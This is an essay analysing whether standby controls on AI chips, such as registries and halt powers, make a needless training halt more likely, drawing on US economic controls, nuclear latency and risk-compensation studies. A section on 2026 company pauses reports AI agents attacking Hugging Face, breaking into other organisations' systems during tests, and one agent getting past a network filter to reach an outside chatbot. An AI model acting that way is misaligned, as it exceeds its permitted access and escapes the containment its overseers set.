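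### Where chips differ from guns

According to an article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, guns are spread across millions of homes, while the chips that matter most for frontier training are in a few very large buildings whose heavy power use makes them easier to detect. A government that wanted to stop the biggest American training runs could probably find them without a registry. A registry would save it more effort in finding mid-sized clusters and chips that change hands, which matter more as better algorithms let dangerous training run on smaller clusters. Smuggled chips would be the hardest to find and are also the least likely to be registered.

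The legal effect is probably weaker too. Registration helps the police in Volokh's example because guns are kept in private homes, and the police need a warrant and a reason to search a particular house. The location of a large commercial data center is rarely secret. But a registry entry might help an official justify searching a small cluster in an office or warehouse.

Gun owners, however, have a protection that chip owners lack. Volokh suggested that even a limited constitutional right to own guns would make modest gun controls easier to pass, because voters would worry less that a total ban would follow. In 2008 the US Supreme Court recognised an individual right to keep a handgun at home, so gun owners can count on the courts to prevent a handgun ban. No comparable right to own AI chips exists, so a hawk on chip smuggling cannot count on the courts to prevent a halt.

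The biggest difference is that a city can confiscate guns whatever other cities do, whereas a country that stops AI training alone may fall behind its rivals. An American registry does not make China stop, so if the pragmatists will back a halt only when rivals halt too, the registry leaves support at 30%. It could still help to bring about an agreement because, as Barnett points out, each state would have to satisfy its rivals that it has no large stock of untracked chips. Registries are therefore likely to do the most to make a halt easier to order when several powers keep them and accept inspections, and fairly little when one country does so alone.

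A halt is also possible without a registry. Barnett and colleagues describe a plan for a moratorium on the production of new AI chips, which rival states could easily verify because it requires only that nobody makes new cutting-edge chips. It would be a looser restraint because existing chips would keep running. But hawks who defeated a registry to prevent a halt would not have ruled out this kind.

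### When a slope can be blocked

In the camera example, Volokh sees two ways to keep the basic system from leading to the full one. A constitution could forbid the full system, or the government could make it expensive, for instance by buying cameras that do not work with face-recognition software.

Chip tracking involves a similar design choice. According to Newsroom America, the Chip Security Act as drafted could rely on facility inspections, company attestations or location signals sent by the chips. Attestations would give the government little more than paperwork, while location signals would give it a working system for finding chips remotely. A legislator who wants to stop smuggling but fears a halt might prefer attestations, though they are easier to evade, and evasion creates the pressure for stricter enforcement that Volokh describes.

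Legislators could also promise in the registry law that no halt will follow. Volokh considered a similar deal for red-light cameras and thought it would carry some moral or political weight, although it could not bind later legislatures. In the four-bloc example, a promise that everyone believed would keep the hawks' support, but the halt supporters would lose their main reason to vote for the registry. If they left, it would get 25% of the vote. A complete block on halts would also eliminate the option value that standby controls are supposed to have. Any compromise has to make needless halts harder to order while leaving warranted ones possible, and it may be hard to tell them apart when the order is given.

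Volokh also warns that refusing a first measure can make the feared later one more likely, if the refusal angers a public that wants something done. An AI accident might provoke that anger. Barnett and colleagues describe a "Last-minute Wake-up" plan for a world in which leaders act only after substantial harm has occurred. It starts with an emergency response and sets up global compute monitoring afterwards. Officials would then have to decide whom to stop without good records of who holds which chips, and they might stop far more than they needed to.

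## Whether the institutions behind the controls push toward a halt

In the four-bloc vote, a registry made a halt more likely just by making it easier, without anyone having to push for one. Critics of standby controls also argue from institutional momentum. They expect the people who run a registry, and the groups that lobbied for it, to look for more to do.

A chip-tracking law could create pressure for a halt even if nobody involved wanted one at the start. If Congress passed one, the Commerce Department would hire inspectors and analysts, who would build up records that nobody else in government has. Other officials would ask them for advice when something went wrong with an AI system. The law's sponsors in Congress, the firms that sell tracking equipment and the campaigners who lobbied for the law would have reasons to defend the budget and ask for wider coverage. After a serious scare,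 only the department would have a list of sites and people who could visit them, so its plan would be the one that reached the president.

The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) that policies shape later politics as well as resulting from it, a process known as policy feedback. People who benefit from a programme organise to protect it, and others make plans that depend on it, so abolishing it becomes harder than never creating it would have been. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs described a ratchet in American government, which grew in wars and depressions and shrank afterwards, but never to the size it would otherwise have been. This was partly because each crisis changed what people thought a government could properly do.

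Pierson's argument applies better to the registry than to the halt. A large cloud company might gain from rules that send small buyers to it, and would then defend them. But it would lose heavily from a halt, which would stop its own training runs or those of its biggest customers. Policy feedback could therefore make a registry very hard to repeal, while some of the registry's strongest supporters would have a reason to oppose a halt. Momentum toward a halt is more plausible in an emergency, when it matters most who has a plan ready.

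### What legislators and voters learn from a first law

Campaigners often say that one win creates momentum for the next. *Political Momentum Slippery Slopes*, an extract from Volokh's article posted on his law blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, explains how this might work. Legislators rarely know how much a vote will hurt them politically, so they guess how strong each lobby is from its recent record. When the House passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure, in 1991, Representative Charles Schumer said that the National Rifle Association had lost its "aura of invincibility". A member who had opposed handgun registration only out of fear of the gun lobby might then have reconsidered, even though neither the lobby's strength nor voters' opinions had changed. Schumer is now among the senators pressing for the Chip Security Act.

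Activists and donors respond to the same signal, since they prefer to spend their time and money on fights that could go either way. A winning movement also has volunteers and paid staff who have media contacts and want to keep their jobs, so it usually finds a new proposal. The effect can also help opponents of a restriction. When New York repealed its state prohibition law in 1923, four years after the Eighteenth Amendment passed by huge margins, opponents of Prohibition began to believe they could win nationally.

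If Congress adds the chip measures to the defense bill, legislators will learn that they can vote against Nvidia and stay in office. That lesson would partly apply to a halt, which Nvidia would presumably also oppose. But the winners would be politicians worried about China, so their victory would be little evidence of the strength of the much smaller movement for a pause. It also wouldn't show what happens to a legislator who opposes the whole AI industry and the businesses that use its products.

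A first law can also change what voters think is right. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* argues that this need not be a mistake. Someone who knows nothing about peyote may reasonably treat the ban on it as evidence that it is dangerous, because Congress presumably asked experts. In 1979 the Supreme Court let the government record the telephone numbers people dialled. When Congress debated similar tracking of internet use in 2001, both sides mostly accepted the telephone ruling and argued about how closely the internet resembled the telephone.

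Volokh suggests, without claiming to have proved it, that laws change attitudes most when four conditions hold:

- Many people, or at least the swing voters, have no strong feelings about the subject.
- Voters are pragmatists who weigh each case rather than followers of a firm ideology.
- The public trusts the legal system in that area, and does not see the law as a favour to a special interest.
- The subject seems complicated enough to leave to experts.

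The last condition plainly holds for AI chips, but the first is less certain. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, reports that the activist Holly Elmore wanted to take the case for a pause to the public because people in most Western countries already dislike AI and want to stop it. If she is right, many voters have made up their minds and a registry will not change their views.

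A chip-tracking law aimed at China might also lead voters to think it normal for the government to know where every advanced chip is. But it would give them no particular reason to think that training large models is dangerous, which they would have to believe to support a halt. As with telephone records, the public would get used to the tool, but someone would still have to make the case for a new use.

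### Halts that do not end

Institutions may matter as much for the length of a halt as for its likelihood. Matthew Barnett (not the MIRI researcher Peter Barnett) argued in the 2023 debate that a pause could last far longer than its supporters intended. According to Astral Codex Ten, he pointed to temporary moratoria that became permanent, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests, and to regulators so strict that they nearly stopped the activity they oversaw, as happened for decades with nuclear plant construction in the US. In his view, a pause that long would either collapse, letting companies use years of accumulated hardware all at once, or need increasingly harsh international pressure to continue. He considered this a strong argument against most forms of pause.

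If a government will lift a halt only when someone proves that the next model is safe, and nobody knows how to prove that, the halt continues by default. Officials also have a reason to keep it in place, because they would be blamed for an accident after lifting it too early but not for a medicine that went undiscovered during the halt. Germany's three-month suspension of its older nuclear reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident led to the closure of every reactor in the country.

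But other moratoria ended. Biologists suspended some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and resumed them under guidelines within about two years. The American government stopped funding certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous in 2014 and started again in 2017. In both cases, someone wrote rules for continuing the work, and researchers who wanted to do it kept asking to resume.

David Manheim, who favoured a regulatory pause in the 2023 debate, was mostly persuaded that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but he did not believe a policy would stay in place indefinitely once everyone agreed it had become irrelevant. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reported that most participants thought a pause would necessarily be temporary, because better algorithms and hardware would eventually let people train dangerous models on ordinary computers. When he cut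 off everyone's access to computing power in a forecasting tool that predicted a technological singularity in 2040, he could delay the date only to 2070. This only partly reassured him, because a hundred years ago, he wrote, people would have thought it impossible for California to effectively ban house building without a police state.

A thirty-year halt would be very long if it turned out to be needless, so people who expect an indefinite pause and people who call it temporary may disagree less than they seem to.

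### Powers that presidents said they did not want

American governments have held several standby powers over the economy, and the documents show what became of them.

*Public Law 91-379*, enacted on 15 August 1970, let the president control prices, rents, wages and salaries, at levels no lower than those of May 1970. The power was to expire at the end of February 1971. A note in the margin of the printed law reads "Standby controls".

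President Richard Nixon had not asked for the power, and he wrote in *Statement on Signing Bill Extending the Defense Production Act* (1970) that he did not intend to use it. He endorsed the view that controls were a last resort for "an extreme emergency such as all-out war". He signed only because the same bill extended a law that the military needed. He added that if Congress really wanted controls, it should make them mandatory. The House had just rejected a mandatory freeze by 270 votes to 11.

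President Nixon used his power to control prices and wages exactly one year after the law granting it was approved. The White House's *Executive Order 11615* (1971) froze most prices, rents and wages for 90 days and required sellers to keep records of their highest recent prices. It also created the Cost of Living Council, whose duties included planning the controls that would follow the freeze. Mandatory controls of some kind remained until 30 April 1974, so the whole period of controls was eleven times as long as the freeze.

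Congress amended this authority three times between August 1970 and the freeze (U.S. Code, 2010), and without an extension it would have ended more than five months before Nixon used it. By 1974 Nixon himself had come to want to keep part of it. In *Statement About the Termination of the Economic Stabilization Program*, Nixon (1974) regretted that Congress had let the authority expire without continuing controls on medical care and construction, which he had proposed keeping. He also said that he did not want to leave the economy under "the shadow of standby controls".

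Congress refused him, so the ratchet did not hold. But some government involvement in prices remained, as Higgs would have predicted. Less than two months after the Cost of Living Council was due to close, Congress created a Council on Wage and Price Stability, which had no power to impose controls. It lasted until 1981, as did oil price controls, which continued under a separate law.

Nixon might not have frozen prices without the standby power. Inflation was high, the dollar was under pressure, and he could have asked Congress for authority, but a public debate would have given firms weeks to raise prices before the freeze. The vote of 270 to 11 also suggests that few members wanted to impose controls themselves. The standby law let them leave the decision to the president, who could act in one evening. This is probably the clearest historical example of a standby control leading to a measure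 its holder had rejected.

### The power that waited ten years

The Credit Control Act took a decade to reach the same point. Schreft's *Credit Controls*, a 1990 study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, traced its history through White House memos. Congress had given presidents power over consumer credit in the 1940s, removed it, restored it and repealed it in 1953. Representative Leonor Sullivan campaigned to bring it back. In December 1969, she and a colleague attached it to a bill that had to pass within days because the government's authority to cap interest rates on savings was about to expire. The credit provision passed without formal hearings. Nixon called it "unnecessary and undesirable" but signed the bill to get the rest of it.

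Both powers became law by being attached to a bill that the president could not easily veto. The sponsors of the chip measures likewise hope to attach them to the annual defense bill.

For ten years no president used the Credit Control Act. When Senator Jesse Helms tried to repeal it in 1979, the administration's chief economist told the Senate that no president had sought to use it, "and properly so", but that repeal would be a mistake because a need might arise. The Federal Reserve, which would have had to run the controls, warned that they might require a large bureaucracy and would usually work worse than other policies, but it saw no reason to give them up. Neither the repeal nor a milder bill requiring Congress to approve any use of the power reached the Senate floor. These officials defended keeping a power they did not want to use, which is a mild form of institutional momentum and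 probably the most common one.

The standby power over credit also encouraged some of the borrowing it was meant to curb. After Alfred Kahn, who chaired the Council on Wage and Price Stability, publicly endorsed credit controls in late 1978, a White House official warned that such talk would make companies borrow early, pushing up interest rates and total credit. By February 1980 a company treasurer in Pittsburgh said he could "smell" controls coming and had hurried to arrange a $50 million credit line. Similarly, if a standby power over AI training led developers to expect a halt, they might buy chips early and bring forward their largest runs. That acceleration would give officials more reason to impose a halt.

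On 14 March 1980, President Jimmy Carter authorised the Federal Reserve to control consumer credit (*Executive Order 12201*, 1980). Less than two years earlier, he had called such controls "inefficient, inequitable and costly to administer". The Federal Reserve had not pushed him to use them. Its chairman, Paul Volcker, told a Senate committee 18 days before the order that he opposed using the act that allowed them. According to Schreft, Carter's advisers supported the controls for political reasons. Inflation had reached an annual rate of 18% in January, a rival for the Democratic nomination was demanding a freeze on wages and prices, and in one poll 65% of Americans favoured government limits on both.

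That winter was close to a test of whether having a standby power matters. Wage and price controls had vocal supporters too, but the authority for them had lapsed in 1974, and a senator threatened to filibuster any attempt to restore it. Credit controls had somewhat more support in Congress, chiefly, Schreft writes, because the president could impose them without a vote there. Only the credit controls, which already had a law behind them, went ahead. The test is imperfect, since Carter disliked wage and price controls anyway and credit controls were a milder step.

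Carter (1980), in *Executive Order 12225*, revoked the controls from 28 July and 11 August, less than five months after they began. Schreft argues that they might have deepened that year's recession, largely by frightening consumers out of spending. Carter wanted to keep the option, and in *Credit Control Revocation*, the announcement that accompanied the order, he warned that he was prepared to use the authority again. But in December Congress gave the act an expiry date, and it lapsed on 30 June 1982. The power seems to have ended more because it was used than because it had gone unused for ten years.

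### Standby powers that nobody used

Gasoline rationing is a counterexample. A 1975 energy law required the executive branch to prepare a rationing plan, and in *Standby Gasoline Rationing Plan Message to the Congress Transmitting the Plan* (1979), President Carter asked Congress to approve one. After the Senate agreed in May, he called the plan "simply a standby measure" in *Standby Gasoline Rationing Plan Statement on Senate Approval of the Plan* (1979), but the House rejected it.

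After the defeat, Congress revised the law on standby rationing in November 1979 through *Public Law 96-102*. The earlier plan had needed Congress's approval, but the final rule, the Department of Energy's *Standby Gasoline Rationing Plan*, would stand unless Congress disapproved it within 30 days. Yet no president ever ordered rationing. The plan was for a severe shortage, which did not come, and distributing coupons nationwide would have been about as large a task as running the food stamp programme.

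Congress then tried to restore standby controls on oil. The Senate agreed to the final text of the Standby Petroleum Allocation Act on 2 March 1982 by 86 to 7 (Voteview, *97th Congress > Senate > Vote 539*, 1982). President Ronald Reagan vetoed it on 20 March, describing its central power in his message as one "I do not have, do not want and do not need" (White House, 1982). Although Congress would have had to approve any use of the controls, he objected that the government would have to keep collecting burdensome data even while they were off, and that people who expected government to step in would prepare less for a shortage. Four days later the Senate voted 58 to 36 to override the veto, five votes short of the two-thirds needed (Voteview, *97th Congress > Senate > Vote 560*, 1982).

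Draft registration is the closest match to a chip registry. Since July 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, American men have had to register with the Selective Service System, which would run any draft. The government's power to conscript them had lapsed in 1973, and Congress would have to pass a new law before anyone could be called up. No draft has followed in the 46 years since, even when wars in Iraq and Afghanistan strained the volunteer army.

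| Power | Created | Purpose | Used? | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Control Act | December 1969 | Limiting credit to fight inflation | Yes, March to August 1980 | 30 June 1982 |
| Economic Stabilization Act | 15 August 1970 | Controlling prices, rents and wages | Yes, from 15 August 1971 | 30 April 1974 |
| Standby gasoline rationing | Required by a 1975 law, revised in 1979 | Sharing out fuel in a severe shortage | No | Fell into disuse in the 1980s |
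| Draft registration | July 1980 | Listing men for a possible draft | No draft | Still in force |
| Standby Petroleum Allocation Act | Passed by the Senate in March 1982 | Allocating oil and controlling its price in a shortage | No | Vetoed on 20 March 1982 |

Presidents used two of the four powers that became law. Both let a president act alone, under a loosely worded trigger, against a problem that voters felt every week. A draft would have needed a new law, and rationing would have needed a severe shortage and a huge administrative effort. This comparison suggests a list of chip owners, with no power to order a halt, would be more like draft registration than the Economic Stabilization Act. A registry in the same law as a presidential power to stop training would be much more worrying to people who fear a halt.

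Five cases cannot show how often standby powers get used, partly because historians write about powers that presidents used or that caused a fight in Congress. They are unlikely to write about a standby power that lapsed unused after 20 years, so the share of two in four is probably too high.

Even an accurate share would not show that the powers caused the measures. Congress gave Nixon the power to control prices because inflation was already serious, and serious inflation makes price controls more likely with or without a standby law. Similarly, a government that builds standby controls on AI compute probably does so because many people are worried about AI, and those worries could lead to a halt even without the controls.

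### Countries that could have built the bomb

Nuclear technology provides a larger sample. A country that can enrich uranium or separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel can make the material for a bomb, a capacity political scientists call nuclear latency. Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach's *Almost Nuclear* (2015) introduced the Nuclear Latency dataset, which covers enrichment and reprocessing plants in 32 countries between 1939 and 2012. Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, so 22 of the 32 had at least some of this capacity and never built one. Japan and Germany have had it for decades.

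The figure of ten also overstates how much the technology itself led countries to build weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and most of the others built their plants to make weapons. India and South Africa come closest to the pattern that critics of standby controls fear, because both had programmes with civilian purposes before they built explosives. However, some Indian scientists had weapons in mind early on, and South Africa later dismantled its arsenal. Without the eight countries that wanted the bomb first, the share is two out of 24, or about 8%.

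Selection also works in the other direction, making latency look safer than it would if every country that wanted a plant had built one. The United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea to give up plans for reprocessing because it feared they would build weapons, so countries likely to use the capacity were less likely to get it. Most of the 22 countries also had outside reasons for restraint, including treaties, inspections, an American security guarantee and the fear of provoking their neighbours. The only equivalent for a government deciding whether to halt its own AI companies would be the fear of falling behind a rival, which disappears if rivals agree to halt together.

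### AI rules that went away

Recent AI policy gives little support to the idea that controls tend to tighten once adopted. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report their largest training runs to the government, and anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. This was the closest the United States has come to a domestic registry of AI compute. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

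In its last days the Biden administration also issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips almost everywhere and capped the number most countries could buy. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

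Both cases show that a new president can easily remove recent controls, but neither tests Pierson's argument well, because policy feedback takes time to develop. The reporting duty rested on an executive order rather than its own statute, and almost nobody had yet built a business or a career around it. The main requirements of the diffusion rule never came into force. A registry that had run for ten years under its own statute, with inspectors and equipment suppliers in many congressional districts, would be much harder to close.

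The withdrawal was not final either, because in November 2026 the same department issued its rule on renting chips abroad, with license requirements for shipments to several countries. The pressure for the new rule came mainly from alarm about China, and the officials whose earlier rule was withdrawn do not seem to have driven it.

The government has also acted against AI models without any standby control designed for the purpose. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone who was not an American national, and Anthropic disabled access to both. The government published neither the order nor its legal basis, but Just Security thought the most likely basis was a 2018 export-control law and called the order's breadth unprecedented. The order restricted the use of finished models and did not halt training. Still, an administration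 that had boasted of removing rules on AI issued it under general powers in response to a sudden worry, and no AI agency had spent years pressing for it.

### Pauses that the companies imposed on themselves

The training pauses of 2026 came from companies. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) for two weeks. The pause came after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, after its models broke into other organisations'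 systems during tests.

OpenAI stopped again in September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and reached an outside chatbot. It paused all other training of its most capable models that involved tool use. According to the Associated Press, it said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

These episodes show that training can stop without a registry or agency, and the first stops were short. They are weaker evidence about a halt ordered by a government. A company that pauses loses money every day and can restart whenever its executives choose, so it has a strong incentive to end the pause soon. An official who lifts a government halt takes a personal risk for benefits that go to other people. OpenAI's September pause is more like what Matthew Barnett described, because its end depends on a judgement that the system is safe enough,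 but OpenAI both makes that judgement and pays for the delay.

### How likely a needless halt would have to be

The worked example gives a way to judge how much momentum would matter. The controls were worth 4.4 on the assumption that governments never order a needless halt. Let q be the probability that the controls lead to a halt if AI is in fact not dangerous. In the example that is true with probability 0.9, so the expected loss from needless halts is

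0.9 × q × the cost of a needless halt.

If the loss from a needless halt is 10, it cancels the whole benefit of the controls when q reaches about 0.49. This is the earlier threshold of 44 percentage points, now measured only over the cases in which AI is harmless. If the loss is 100, as large as the loss from the catastrophe, it cancels the benefit when q is only about 0.05.

A halt that costs 100 is one that never ends and gives up most of what AI could have offered. Between the two figures lies the more realistic case in which a needless halt usually ends but sometimes sticks. Suppose it costs 10 if it ends and 100 if it becomes permanent:

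| Chance that a needless halt becomes permanent | Expected cost of a needless halt | The controls stop paying when q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 28 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 55 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 100 | 0.05 |

These thresholds slightly favor the controls because they assume that a warranted halt always ends on time. If warranted halts also had a 20% chance of becoming permanent, the threshold in the second row would fall from 0.17 to 0.13. If the chance were above about 80%, the controls would not be worth their premium even if officials never made a mistake.

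None of the historical figures is an estimate of q, but they give a rough sense of which thresholds q could reach. Presidents used half of the standby powers in the table that became law. If every use had been needless and had happened only because the power existed, q would be at the threshold for short halts, but both assumptions are too harsh. The nuclear figure, 8% after excluding the countries that wanted weapons from the start, is far below that threshold. If needless halts are short, momentum alone is therefore unlikely to make the controls do more harm than good. If they are permanent, both figures exceed the threshold, and the case for the controls depends on either a much stronger barrier to ordering a halt or a reliable way to end one.

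The history of past controls is more encouraging about how long a halt might last than the arguments in the 2023 debate. The credit controls ended in five months and the price controls in under three years, although Nixon wanted to keep some of the price controls. But voters saw the effects of those controls in shops and on their credit cards, and they complained. The losses from an AI halt would mostly be products and discoveries that nobody had seen yet. In that respect, a halt would be more like California's restrictions on building houses, which have lasted for decades, partly because the people who would have lived in the unbuilt houses do not vote there.

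## How standby controls could make a halt less likely

Cheaper enforcement and institutional momentum would make a halt more likely, but standby controls could also make one less likely. Ministers who trust the controls may let AI development go further, or treat being prepared as a reason not to decide whether to halt it. Chip owners may hide hardware before the controls take effect, and a campaign for controls may provoke a backlash. Any of these could make a government less willing to order a warranted halt or less able to carry one out.

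### Risk compensation

The worked example assumed that the controls do not change the danger itself. Risk compensation would break that assumption. With a 0.1 probability of danger, the controls cut the expected loss from 8.2 to 3.8. If their existence led companies or ministers to take more risk, and the probability rose to p, the expected loss with the controls would be

p × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100) + 1 = 28p + 1

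This reaches 8.2 when p is about 0.26, so the controls would have to make a real danger more than two and a half times as likely before they did more harm than good. That break-even probability would fall to about 0.13 if a halt cost 50, or if the controls raised a halt's chance of success only to 0.5.

The best-known evidence for risk compensation comes from cars. Engineering studies implied that annual US highway deaths would have been 20% higher without the safety devices the government had made compulsory. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that drivers' responses and other offsets had cancelled almost all of that benefit. His data suggested that fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and non-fatal accidents increased. Peltzman recalled in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* that his research assistant had compared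 actual death rates with an estimate of the rates without seat belts and could find no benefit.

Later studies were more favourable to the devices. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the engineering benefits appeared to far outweigh it. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that seat belt use reduced total traffic deaths, though by much less than the federal safety agency had estimated, and found no significant evidence that belted drivers took more risks. The paper's entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications records a successful replication from 2023, which linked the stricter type of seat belt law to 5 to 9% fewer deaths among vehicle occupants. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) noted that most tests had found some offsetting behaviour, but had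 used aggregate data, which cannot show whether the drivers who had the devices were the ones who became less careful.

Studies of face masks also found some compensation. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used phone location data and the different dates of American mask orders. It found that people under an order spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home on average and went to restaurants more often, though it was unclear whether this raised or lowered transmission overall. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* reports compensation that was "at best partial".

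Complete offsetting, which the 0.26 threshold requires, therefore looks unusual. But drivers get feedback that officials would not. Officials would find out whether a halt works only by ordering one, so they could overrate the controls for years. Suppose they believe a halt would succeed 80% of the time, so they let the danger rise to 0.26. If the true figure is 50%, the expected loss is about 15, nearly twice what it would be without controls. If one government took more risk because it trusted its own controls, people in other countries would also bear extra risk without the protection, much as pedestrians did in Peltzman's data.

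No government has yet been able to rely on a working halt, so the closest evidence about AI comes from a game. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people race in pairs. Each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

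People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%. They seemed to choose it more often at 10%, but from the second round on the difference was not statistically significant after controlling for the state of the race. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, or when they were falling behind. If governments behaved like this, a safety device that reduced the danger would not change their choices much, but a rival's progress would. Controls shared by several powers might reduce risk-taking, because each could see that the others were not racing ahead. However, the players had only their own winnings at stake, and the experiment did not test how they would respond to a safety device.

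Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) turn the worry about safety devices into a general argument against AI safety. In *AI Safety*, they imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk will help her climb higher but not stop her falling, so giving it to her makes the fall worse. Similarly, if AI is certain to fail at some point, and failures get worse as AI gets more powerful, then a safety measure that delays the first failure does harm.

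A halt is meant to stop the climb, so standby controls resemble the chalk only if officials never use them or they fail when needed. The philosophers would probably reply that one or the other is likely, because they count regulators and physical power cutoffs among the bottlenecks that limit how reliable safety can be. In the worked example, the controls fail one time in five. Even so, the harm from the catastrophe would have to rise from 100 to about 320 to cancel out their benefit. People who already expect the catastrophe to be human extinction may doubt that it could get three times worse.

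### Whether being ready replaces deciding

A minister under pressure to do something about AI could point to a registry, and the pressure might ease. Pause advocates have the most to lose from this, but those who write about chip controls mostly ask for the controls and the pause together. *Building the Pause Button*, a page by the international campaign group PauseAI, urges governments to list every company and data center that has AI chips, license the use of the chips and invest in tamper-proof hardware. The group rejects the view that it is too early to pause.

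Scher and colleagues would likewise accept less demanding steps first and stronger ones as political will grows. But they object to stopping at those first steps, and they reject the suggestion that governments could simply wait and pause later. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities, and that a halt has to come before anyone has trained such a system.

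Experiments on climate policy have found this kind of substitution. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that people supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose a small measure that enrolled households in green energy by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the small measure would achieve and played down the cost of the tax. A chip registry might similarly make a halt look unnecessary, but people would be less likely to mistake a list of chips for a solution to dangerous AI than to mistake green energy for a solution to climate change.

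The worked example puts a limit on how much substitution matters. It assumed that officials always try to halt a real danger. Suppose this remains true without the controls, but officials who have the controls keep putting the decision off. For the controls to break even, officials would need to order a halt in only about 39% of the cases that warranted one. The threshold is that low because a halt without the controls works only one time in five.

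Many people who oppose an immediate pause favour a conditional pause, a commitment to stop once AI reaches a defined level of danger. The trigger might be a model passing most of the tests in a set that checks whether it can copy itself and keep running without human help. Supporters expect wider agreement on this plan because most people accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and because no company has to give up anything it is already doing. Safety researchers could also study more capable models before the pause. Standby controls suit this plan because the commitment is of little use if nobody can enforce the pause when the condition is met.

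Suppose the controls are in place, and the government can either order a halt at once or wait and order one only if it recognises a real danger in time. The better choice depends heavily on how likely the danger seems. In the worked example, a successful halt ordered at once brings a loss of 10 even if AI turns out to be harmless. Waiting avoids that loss if AI is harmless, but leads to catastrophe whenever officials miss the danger.

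| Probability of danger | Waiting is better if officials recognise a real danger in time in more than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0% of cases |
| 20% | 56% of cases |
| 30% | 74% of cases |
| 50% | 89% of cases |

Someone who estimates the danger at 10% should always be willing to wait, while someone who estimates it at 50% should wait only if officials would detect it almost nine times in ten. Existing tests are far too unreliable to guarantee that. Both people could accept the same registry and still disagree about when to use it.

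Some supporters of a moratorium concede that governments could not currently monitor or enforce an immediate pause. This gives even people who want to stop now a reason to build the controls first. With the danger at 50%, an immediate halt without controls has an expected loss of 42 in the example. Building the controls and then ordering the halt would lower the loss to 19, while building them and never ordering one would raise it to 51. Building first is therefore better if officials have more than about a 28% chance of following through. A pause advocate who thinks the chance is lower has a coherent reason to hold out for a halt now.

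Some people would accept a halt before the means of enforcing it are complete. *We're Not Ready*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that an American moratorium on training runs above the level of the day's best models would probably be a good thing, even without signs of progress on international enforcement. A 2023 proposal tried to make stopping the default. Every country would pass a law banning, from 2025, the training of models larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, unless an international body had reviewed them. No country passed such a law.

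Delaying a pause could also make it less useful. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab that pauses for 12 months while its supply of compute keeps growing. Part of the risk builds up for as long as a model of a given capability exists. A pause adds to this risk while the lab holds its current model, but the lab then has more compute and spends less time at the later, more dangerous levels. A pause at the start adds 0.028 to the total hazard (for small values, roughly a probability) and later avoids 0.201. The amount avoided changes little with the pause's start date, but the added hazard grows as the model being held gets more dangerous, so a pause that begins after about month 12.8 raises the total risk.

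This is a problem for conditional pauses, which by design begin when models are already fairly dangerous. But the result applies to a pause of fixed length, and a late halt could still be worthwhile if it lasted until someone had solved the safety problem. The result also assumes that the risk from each advance rises only in proportion to its speed. If rapid catching-up were more dangerous than that, even the early pause could add risk.

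### Hiding chips before the controls bind

Controls that governments discuss for years give people time to prepare for them. Barnett gives no example of the state stockpiling he warns about, and the nearest real cases concern export controls. Press reports in 2023 described Chinese technology companies ordering billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, partly because they expected Washington to tighten its rules. This shows that buyers respond to restrictions they expect, but because the purchases were legal, it doesn't show whether anyone would hide chips from a registry.

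A similar argument applies to price controls. A firm that expects a freeze has reason to raise its prices first, so talk of standby controls could cause some of the inflation the controls are meant to stop. The nearest precedent is the credit controls of 1980, but the evidence from them is mainly one official's warning and one company treasurer's account of his own haste, which is weak support for a claim about prices or chips.

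Firms sometimes respond to the threat of controls with restraint instead of hoarding. When American drugmakers feared price regulation in the early 1990s, several promised not to raise prices faster than inflation, partly in the hope of making regulation unnecessary. A few large AI companies might slow down for the same reason, though safety incidents are a simpler explanation for their pauses in 2026. Restraint makes sense for a firm big enough to influence whether the controls arrive. Small buyers, and states that expect foreign powers to impose the rules, have more to gain from hoarding.

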